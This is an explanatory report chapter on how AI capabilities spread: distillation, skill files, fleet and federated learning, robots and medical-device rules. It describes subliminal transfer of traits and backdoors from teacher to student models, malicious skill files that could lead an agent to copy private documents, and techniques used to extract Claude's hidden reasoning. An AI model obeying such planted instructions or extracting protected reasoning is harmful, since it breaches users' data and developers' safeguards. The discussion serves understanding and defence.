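A stronger teacher isn't always better. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested distillation during pretraining, with teachers that had each seen 300 billion tokens. A teacher the same size as the student (1.7 billion weights) improved the student's results by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion weights improved them by 2.8%. The larger teacher's probabilities may be too complex for a small student to match. When students learned from written reasoning, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that much stronger teachers were usually worth using. However, three of the tasks, including one about spotting logical fallacies,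 benefited little from any teacher.

The size of the student also matters. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching the teacher's probabilities improved a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.3 points on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion weights gained nothing on the same problems, although they still had plenty of room to improve.

These students are all small models, and nobody outside the companies has measured how much distillation adds to a large one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's data, and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS also notes that Chinese models are closer to American ones in coding than on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. This pattern fits the idea that they copied the easier abilities, but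 it fits equally well if their developers concentrated on useful ones.

The main disagreement is about reinforcement learning, which the best models now depend on. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has helped build the open Olmo models, argues that another model's answers can't replace a student model's own attempts in this training. CNAS replies, in effect, that a developer can use a stronger model to grade those attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that this helps much, because graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use this way. His argument seems sound for today's most expensive models. It is weaker for coding tasks with a cheap automatic check, where the developer hardly needs another model as a grader but can still use one to write the tasks.

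A model trained to imitate another can still surpass it. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to distillation from Opus inside Anthropic.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher with a strong preference for a particular animal to generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format, then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. In one experiment, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, up from 12%. They called this transfer of traits subliminal learning. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also sometimes gave harmful answers.

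The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting illustrates how this can happen. The base has weights (1, 1). Extra training gives the teacher its "trait" by raising its output for the input (1, 0) from 1 to 3, which changes its weights to (3, 1). The student starts from the base and is trained only on the teacher's answer for (1, 1), which is 4. The student's own answer is 2, so training raises both weights equally, to (2, 2). Its output for (1, 0) is now 2, halfway from the base's 1 to the teacher's 3, although it was never trained on that input.

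Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the base's, and let g be the direction that increases the output for some input. Training the student to match the teacher on that input moves its weights by an amount proportional to (g · Δ)g. The part of this movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to (g · Δ)², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher in that direction, whatever the input is about. The proof covers one small step and requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In their experiments, the effect mostly vanished when the two models had different bases.

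According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of traits to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Removing those positions from the training mostly stopped the transfer. Teachers can also pass on backdoors, hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour, in the same way. Zhao and Zhong found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) that a student sometimes acquires a trait similar to its teacher's instead of the same one.

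Whether the teacher and student need a shared base model is less clear than it seemed in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. For example, the student chose tigers 8.4% of the time before training on numbers from a teacher that favored tigers, and 2.6% afterward. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically reliable transfer between small models with different starting weights, training text and sizes. A shared base therefore isn't strictly necessary, though being closely related in other ways may still help.

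The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to training the student through an adapter. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to check for the GPT models in the original experiments.

A developer that distils its own models is most at risk, because the teacher and student often share a base model. The developer can't find the problem by reading the data, so it has to test the teacher before using it and the student afterwards.

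### Which data companies keep apart

Developers can all train their models on roughly the same public web. The non-profit Common Crawl regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages, and these made up well over half of the training mix for both GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama model. Newer copies include a lot of text written by chatbots, so a developer may unintentionally train on its rivals' outputs.

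Developers can also share more specialised data. Nvidia publishes the data it uses to refine its Nemotron models, and much of it came from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize sell expert-written examples and training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to check the results. Two developers who buy the same environment can train their models in the same skill, but each has to pay for its own training, unlike someone who downloads finished weights.

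Users' conversations are the data that companies guard most carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on some consumer chats but not, by default, on business customers' data. Google's 2025 terms for developers similarly allowed it to use requests from its free service to improve its products, but not requests from paying customers. Cloud companies add another barrier. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share customers' prompts or the answers with the companies whose models it hosts.

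These rules stop lessons from one business from reaching its competitors through the next model. A hospital's corrections to its assistant stay with the hospital, even if every other hospital would benefit from them. The restriction is contractual, however, so a developer can train on the data if its owner agrees, as happened when Cursor's data helped train Grok.

Developers also don't share their models' hidden reasoning, their methods for filtering web pages, or the tests and graders they use in reinforcement learning. These help explain why companies that start from the same web text end up with models of very different quality.

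### The dispute over copying Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Interconnects reports that companies have rarely enforced this rule and that many smaller developers have probably broken it. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer for OpenAI asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

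- DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others used it to grade answers.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.
- MiniMax had over 13 million, mostly about coding and tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

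Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed these requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure they used. It says other companies had seen the same activity in some cases, and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It hasn't published this evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

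Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used for Olmo 3, and he thinks it could noticeably improve a model. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. The amount of data doesn't translate directly into ability, however. Lambert warns that outputs from a good teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, so using them well takes research.

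The reported scale then grew sharply, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. In September, Anthropic described five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The same month, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the four already mentioned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

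China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies over the allegations. It had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

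The ministry is right that distillation is normal and that American companies learn from Chinese models, as Nvidia's data shows. But Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, so learning from them is different from opening thousands of false accounts to get around a ban. Lambert makes a similar distinction. He would call the use of false accounts abuse of access rather than distillation, because he fears that rules against "distillation" would mostly hurt academics and small companies.

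Zhang Yiming, the founder of the large Chinese developer ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have responded mainly by protecting the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an Anthropic experiment on how much this reasoning helps in training another model. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

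Anthropic's newer models therefore come with several restrictions. New developer accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, because editing had let attackers keep trying different ways to extract the model's reasoning. Filters screen for requests to reveal the reasoning, such as asking the model to translate its earlier thoughts into another language. They wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic also limits accounts that keep trying, charges for blocked requests, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. It says it has lost meaningful revenue by turning these customers away.

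Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to reasoning. It can't include campaigns Anthropic hasn't found. Attackers can still collect ordinary answers and summaries, and in Anthropic's experiment the student model trained on summaries was less than nine points behind.

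OpenAI announced similar protections in November. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The protections do make a model harder for its users to supervise.

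Governments have done less than the companies. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill in April to identify and punish foreign distillers. But as of mid-October the US hadn't put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

### What a skill file contains

A skill file can pass on an ability without any training. It is a set of written instructions, sometimes with programs and reference documents, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Every major agent product now supports skill files, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026). The programmer whose assistant used npm on Monday could write one like this:

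```
name: choose-package-manager
description: Use before installing or removing a JavaScript library.

Look in the project's main folder for a lock file.
If you find pnpm-lock.yaml, use pnpm.
If you find package-lock.json, use npm.
If you find both or neither, ask the user.
```

This is more useful than a note that one project uses pnpm, because it works in projects the programmer has never seen. The agent uses it in four steps:

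1. The software around the model puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context.
2. The model compares the descriptions with its task and asks to open a skill that seems relevant.
3. The software adds the full instructions to the context.
4. The model follows them, opening other documents or running the included programs if necessary.

Loading only the descriptions at first saves space. If each description takes 50 tokens and each full skill takes 3,000, a library of 100 skills uses 5,000 tokens at the start instead of 300,000. The model may still fail to open the right skill, just as an agent may fail to search its notes. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) adds that a description can influence the agent even if the agent never opens the skill.

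A skill file works with any model that can read it, so it still works after a change of base model that would make an adapter useless. However, it can convey much less than weights can. For example, a file can explain how to choose a package manager, but it can't make a model that is weak at programming good at it.

### When another model uses the skill

Skills often help models that didn't write them. In *Work2Skill* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills from recordings of people using a computer, then each tried both sets on 64 tasks. Both models did better with either set than with no skills. GPT-5.5 completed six more tasks with its own skills than with Qwen's, a difference of 9.38 percentage points. Qwen remained well behind GPT-5.5 even with the better skills.

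The results vary widely, though. *SkillGen* (2026) covers 120 cases in which one model used another's skill. The skill raised the score by more than five points in 42% of them, but lowered it in 30%. The strongest models didn't always write the best skills. On a test of household tasks in a text game, the most useful skills came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

Instructions written by a strong model may leave out steps that only a weaker model needs spelled out, which can mislead the weaker model. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a skill written for GPT-5.4 lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on a spreadsheet test from 48.0% to 39.5%, though it raised the older GPT-4.1-mini's score from 15.5% to 25.5%. The researchers then compared the strong and weak models' attempts and added what the weak one was missing to the skill, which raised GPT-4.1-mini's score to 48.5%. The revised skill also helped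 GPT-5.4, which scored 59.0% with no skill, 67.5% with the original, and 76.5% with the revision.

The way a skill is produced also affects how well it transfers to other models. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave four weaker models three skill libraries that Claude Opus 4.6 had written using different methods. Two of the libraries helped, but the models did worse with the third, produced by a method called AutoSkill, than with no skills.

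Written instructions that help a model with one task can hurt its performance on another, even when the subject matter is similar. *GRASP* (2026) tested such instructions, called skills, with an open OpenAI model on tasks involving medical records. Skills learned from one test, FHIR-AgentBench, raised the model's score on that test from 51.5% to 58.2%. Skills from two other medical tests lowered it to 47.2% and 45.7%, slightly below the 48.3% it scored with skills from a general database test.

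Most experiments also give the agent a suitable skill at the start. In real use, an agent has to choose from whatever its owner has installed, and it may have memories that conflict with the skill. The published gains are therefore probably higher than most users would get. *SkillBuffBench* is designed to test agents under these real-use conditions, but its first version reports no results.

### Wrong and malicious files

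Installing a skill file from a stranger carries risks similar to running a stranger's program, since the agent may follow the file's instructions with all the access its user has given it. A malicious file could instruct the agent to copy private documents or change a security setting while it does the job the user asked for. The harmful part can be in a program that comes with the skill or in ordinary sentences, which a virus scanner may not recognise as harmful. An attacker could also describe the skill very broadly so that the agent opens the file for unrelated tasks.

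An honest mistake can spread just as easily. If the programmer had written in the file to use pnpm everywhere and the whole team had installed that file, every assistant on the team would wrongly use pnpm in projects that use npm.

A team can reduce these risks by reading each file before installing it, using only the version it has read, and testing the agent with and without the file. Limiting which files and websites the agent can reach also helps, even if the reviewers miss something. Errors are easier to find in a skill file than in a list of numbers from a biased teacher, because a person can read the instructions. However, correcting the original file doesn't correct installed copies unless their users install the update.

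## Shared learning in phones, cars, robots and medical devices

A company that makes cars, phones or robots can usually update the software in every unit it has sold, so data from one unit can improve all the others. Typically, each device records a few selected cases, the company trains a central model on them, and the devices download the new weights. The model on each device doesn't change between updates. If the company can't or doesn't want to collect the raw data, the devices can do some of the training themselves.

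### How a fleet of cars learns

Pooling experience helps most with rare events. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, drivers covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 using the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). If a hazard occurs once in a million miles, the fleet would have encountered it about 2,000 times that year. A single car driven 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 83 years.

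The system uses eight cameras and a neural network that runs on a computer in the car. Tesla trains the network on video clips to imitate good human driving, including in emergencies that most drivers never face. The car processes camera images itself by default, and Tesla promises in its *Customer Privacy Notice* that recordings go to the company for "fleet learning" only if the owner agrees. A clip can be several megabytes, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, so uploading everything would be impractical.

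Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time, explained in a 2021 talk how the company chose which data to collect from its cars. Engineers wrote 221 triggers, conditions such as a mismatch between a car's radar and camera readings that make the car save a short clip. They also ran new networks in customers' cars, without letting the networks steer, to find situations the networks handled badly. They added those situations to the training data and repeated the process seven times. Tesla has since redesigned much of the system, so its current triggers may be quite different.

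Waymo, which runs robotaxis, described a similar cycle in December 2025. Software called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. The new version goes out to the cars only after a safety review.

An update doesn't necessarily reach the whole fleet. In 2026, Tesla began releasing version 14.3 of its FSD system to cars with its HW4 computer, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. Owners of cars with older computers had to wait or do without.

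As far as is publicly known, no production car changes the weights of its own driving network on the road. If cars did this, each would soon run a version nobody had tested. But with frozen weights, a driver may have to correct the same mistake at the same junction every morning until the company fixes it for everyone.

### More data, worse driving

A large fleet doesn't guarantee that a system will drive well. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, agrees that Tesla's data are valuable but argues that you can't tell from miles driven when a system is ready to drive alone. By February 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, a rate Electrek puts at about four times that of human drivers in similar conditions. The comparison is rough because robotaxi operators have to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't.

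Training on new data can make a driving model worse. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two planners, which are models that choose a car's path once other software has identified the objects around it. They trained the planners on 413,939 examples of human driving, divided into seven groups by type of scene, one group at a time. Then they let each planner drive in simulation for 20 seconds at a time and scored it from 0 to 1.

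| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapter | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapter with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapter with restricted updates | 0.406 | 0.832 |

The restricted updates avoid changing the adapter in directions that earlier groups relied on. The two apparent gains for Diffusion Planner are well within the margin of error, and they disappeared when the test grew from 64 scenes to 720. In the larger test, every updated version tested did worse than the original.

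Some serious regressions don't show up in the averages. Diffusion Planner originally passed 48 of 56 test scenes on basic safety and progress, but it failed 28 of those 48 after the ordinary adapter updates. Training on the same seven groups in reverse order raised the score for the same kind of adapter from 0.318 to 0.776.

A developer could easily miss this damage by relying on a quicker test, which compares the planner's path with the one a human driver took, without letting the planner's mistakes affect what happens next. PlanTF improved on that test in 6 of its 12 main runs, but it got worse in all 12 when it had to drive in simulation.

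These results don't show that fleet learning fails in practice, because Li and colleagues simulated the stream of new data, and a car company would probably mix new clips with old ones instead of training on one type of scene at a time. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss, though the planners still didn't beat the original versions. A company therefore has good reason to compare every update with the version already on the road, including on scenes that version handled well.

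### Averaging weights instead of collecting data

People will share video of a road more readily than their private messages. Federated learning allows a company to learn from messages without collecting them. A server sends the current model to many phones, each phone trains it briefly on its own data, and the server averages the results:

θ<sub>new</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub>/n) θ<sub>k</sub>

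Here θ<sub>k</sub> is the weights from phone k, n<sub>k</sub> is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total number of examples across all phones, so a phone with twice as many examples counts twice as much.

For example, suppose a tiny keyboard model has a single weight, the probability that the next word after "see you" is "tomorrow". Three phones each set this weight to match their owner's messages:

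| Phone | Times the owner typed "see you" | Times "tomorrow" came next | Weight after training | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| B | 30 | 12 | 0.4 | 30% |
| C | 60 | 12 | 0.2 | 60% |

The server calculates 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. It would have got the same result by collecting all the messages, since "tomorrow" came next in 32 cases out of 100. A plain average of the three weights would be 0.47, because it would give phone A's ten examples far too much influence.

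Averaging works less neatly in real networks, because changes to different weights interfere. In the earlier merging example, applying the changes for tasks B and D at half strength gave the weights (2.5, 1.5), which solved D but not B. Federated learning can improve on this by repeating the process. If one phone holds task B and another holds task D, and both start again from the average, the next round gives (2.75, 1.5) and the one after that about (2.81, 1.44). The weights approach (3, 1), which solves both tasks. Each extra round takes time and battery power, and the phones have to download and upload the weights again.

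### What the weights can reveal

Keeping messages on the phone doesn't make them completely private. In the example, the weight phone A sends to the server shows that its owner follows "see you" with "tomorrow" 80% of the time. A larger model might memorise a name or a phone number.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any one phone's contribution. In a simplified version, phones A and B agree on a random number, which A adds to its update and B subtracts from its own. Either result is meaningless alone, but the random number cancels out when the server adds the two.

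The finished model could still reveal something about one person, so developers also use differential privacy. They limit how much any one user can change the model, and add random noise to the combined update. The guarantee compares training with and without one user's data:

P(result with the user) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result without the user) + δ

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports a privacy guarantee of ε = 8.9 and δ = 10<sup>−10</sup> for the Spanish model that Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, used in 2022. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. No company had previously announced a formal guarantee of this kind for a neural network in public use that was trained directly on user data.

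Google Research describes this as a reasonable level of privacy, but the formal limit is very loose. It allows a factor of e<sup>8.9</sup>, or about 7,300, compared with 2.7 for ε = 1. The limit covers the worst case, and the real leak is probably much smaller, but the formula doesn't prove that. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but usually make the keyboard's predictions worse.

### Gboard today

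*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, Google was using federated learning with differential privacy for every Gboard language model trained on user data. Google had launched dozens of these models and retired the older models that lacked the privacy guarantee. Adapting small models to the way people type on phones improved the main measures of typing performance by 3% to 13%.

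Google also reduced how much the models have to learn from users. It had a large language model turn web articles into chat messages and invent conversations between relatives, then used this text for the first stage of training small keyboard models. These models predicted the next word 22.8% more accurately, in relative terms, than models that started with ordinary web text. Xu and Zhang still found that training on real typing made a significant difference.

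This approach works for small models that predict words, but most phones can't train a large one. Gboard's proofreading feature uses a large model, so Google has phones train a small model that helps identify the artificial examples that most resemble real typing. The large model learns mainly from those examples. Google also uses differential privacy to discover words that people type but that are missing from the keyboard's vocabulary, as Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* describes.

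### When one model doesn't suit everyone

Even perfect averaging can produce a model that suits none of its users. In the three-phone example, the shared model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 32%, although phone A's owner chooses it 80% of the time. More rounds won't help, because the owners choose different words in the same context.

Factories have the same difficulty with predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to forecast when a machine will fail. *Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (2026) explains that ordinary federated learning assumes one model is best for every participant. Each factory could train its own model instead, but a factory with few recorded failures would have little data to train it on.

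A compromise is to start with a shared model and adapt it to each machine. *A Synthetic Multivariate Refrigerator Time-Series Dataset for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a test with simulated refrigerators. A model trained on 17 refrigerators detected 36 of 59 failures in ten others. Adapting the model to each of the ten raised the number detected to 54 and cut false alarms from 24 to 13. The average warning time fell from 133 hours to 101, possibly because some of the additional failures showed signs only shortly before they happened. Data from real refrigerators would be messier, so the size of the improvement may differ.

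Sharing should be easiest between nearly identical machines, and much of the evidence comes from such machines. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance (2026)* covers 72 machines at nine sites, all from one product family and with the same sensors. According to the paper, good results on new machines from this group don't establish that the method would work at a new site or on another type of machine.

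### Robots that practise

Robots can also improve by practising. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Their model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For each new task, the researchers first showed it more demonstrations and then repeated this cycle:

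1. The robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. The researchers train a second model to estimate how many steps remain until success.
3. They use those estimates to label the robots' actions as good or bad.
4. They retrain the robot model with the labels as part of its input. When the robot next works, its input carries the "good" label, so it acts as it did in its better moments.

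The label depends on whether the robot made faster progress than expected. If V is minus the number of steps that should remain, the advantage of what the robot does over N steps is:

A = V<sub>after</sub> − V<sub>before</sub> − N

Suppose the robot is expected to need 600 more steps, and 50 steps later it is expected to need only 500. Then A = −500 + 600 − 50 = 50, so the robot has made more progress than expected. If the robot instead drops the shirt and 650 steps remain, A is −100. The researchers label an action good if A is above a threshold for the task, and they always label an operator's corrections good. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts too.

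| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Cardboard boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| One T-shirt, with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% success |

On espresso and a wider range of laundry, practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, and a factory used the boxes they assembled. But box assembly slowed down after the first round before it improved.

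Amin and colleagues collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and then sent the robots back to work, so the robots didn't learn during the tasks themselves. Each retraining started from the original pretrained model and used all the data collected so far, which helped prevent the model from drifting over several rounds. People still had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and step in when something went wrong, so practice took a lot of human time.

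Four robots contributed to each round of T-shirt practice, so each benefited from the others' attempts. In 2026 Physical Intelligence published π0.7, a more general successor to π∗0.6. The company calls it a "steerable generalist" in the title, as cited in *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026).

### Moving a skill to a different body

The robots that practised with π∗0.6 all had the same setup of two arms, grippers and cameras. Sharing a skill between robots with different bodies is harder, because the same command can produce a different movement and the cameras view the work from a different angle.

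In the best-known test of shared learning between different kinds of robot, in 2023, Google DeepMind and many university laboratories combined over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot into a collection called Open X-Embodiment. They then tested Google's own robot on tasks that appeared in recordings from a smaller arm, the WidowX, but not in the Google robot's training data. A model trained without the other robots' recordings succeeded 27.3% of the time, and one trained with them succeeded 75.8% of the time. Leaving out the main set of WidowX recordings lowered the rate to 42.8%, so much of the improvement came from those recordings.

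This is good evidence that robots can share skills between bodies, but the two bodies were fairly similar. Both were single arms with a simple gripper, and the researchers described their movements in the same format. Transfer from one of these arms to a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands could be much weaker.

Even a modest change of hardware can make old data less useful. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) examined two robot setups that had different cameras and gripper controls but whose arms moved the same way. Recordings from the old setup didn't help while the robot was still bad at the task on the new one. They helped a lot once it was moderately good, and less as it approached its best performance. A company that redesigns its robots may need new recordings before the old ones become useful.

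### Why medical AI is usually locked

Most AI in medical devices is locked, meaning it doesn't change between releases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A manufacturer that changes the device later generally has to apply again. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, partly through performance tests.

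Like the EU's exemption for planned changes to high-risk AI, a predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued its current advice on them for AI devices in August 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

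Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans as the old one and raises no more false alarms. If a retrained version passes, the company can release it without another application. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

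Dabek and colleagues found these plans in only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a method for making them, an assessment of their effects and a way to notify users.

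The other 751 devices can still change, but their manufacturers may need a new authorisation each time. A manufacturer that has a plan also may not have used it. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to predict which changes it will want, and decide how to test them, before it has seen how the device performs in hospitals.

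This would be especially difficult for a medical chatbot, which can fail in many more ways than software that checks scans for one disease. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, but apparently none that used generative AI.

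## How far a capability spreads once it is learned

A new ability can reach every instance of one model within minutes, but it usually takes months to appear in another developer's models. These delays affect whether one developer could get far ahead of the others by using what its systems learn. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility long before modern chatbots existed.

### The 2008 dispute

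Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog in late 2008 whether a single AI could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. They disagreed partly about how easily AI systems could trade what they learned. If they could do so easily, improvements would spread through the whole economy. If not, each system would keep its own gains, which could then build on each other within that system.

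Yudkowsky thought AI systems would have difficulty trading what they had learned. AI projects at the time used very different designs, and nobody could buy learned knowledge and plug it into a new program. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but the program still had to do its own learning. He expected this difficulty even between two systems running the same code. If both see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". He thought closely related systems might be an exception if their designers had built them to trade with each other.

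Hanson replied that most technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on one. He expected commercial developers to adopt common standards, because groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. He also thought an intelligent system would need a huge amount of accumulated knowledge, which would make sharing more valuable.

People who have revisited the debate disagree about who was right. The case for Hanson is that designs did standardise. Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, and most language models use one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Developers also reuse parts of trained networks and average the weights of related models. The case for Yudkowsky is that developers still train new base models from scratch and discard most of what the old weights contained. Averaging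 works only when the models share a starting point, and separately trained language models have no good way to exchange knowledge directly.

These verdicts differ mainly because they rest on different definitions of sharing. If sharing means moving learned content directly from one network into another, Yudkowsky was largely right. The two tiny networks in the earlier averaging example had the same design and did the same job, yet their average was useless. But he was too pessimistic about related models, because anyone with a model's weights needs only minutes to copy everything it has learned.

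Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky if sharing means that one system's ability ends up in another by any route. A model can learn from another model's answers, or follow its skill files, even if their internal representations have nothing in common. But Yudkowsky noticed that cheap computing makes it easier to share data and repeat the learning, which is roughly how distillation works. Hanson was less accurate about what developers would share. He had hopes for Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand, but today's models learned mostly from ordinary text.

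For the question they cared about, whether one project could leave the others behind, the route probably matters less than the delay.

### From one copy to another company

| Where the ability goes | What carries it | Typical delay | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other instances of the same model | A shared note or skill file, or new weights | Seconds for a note; about five hours for weights in Cursor's live training | Most instances don't share a memory |
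| Other customers of the same developer | A later model trained on many customers' data | Usually months | Privacy rules, contracts, and lessons that suit only one customer |
| Other developers' models | Published weights and research, distillation, staff who change jobs | About two to seven months for open-weight models to match closed ones | Secrecy and the cost of training |

The correction about pnpm could reach the programmer's whole team on Monday afternoon through a shared file. It would probably never reach another developer's model in that form, but the general habit of checking which package manager a project uses might get there a year later.

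Researchers have measured how long capabilities take to spread between developers mostly by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are private. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days until an open-weight model matches a closed model's score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. A Hugging Face report uses an overall ranking, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

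Other comparisons each cover one kind of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate for the same field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

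| Measure | Date | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, Epoch AI | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
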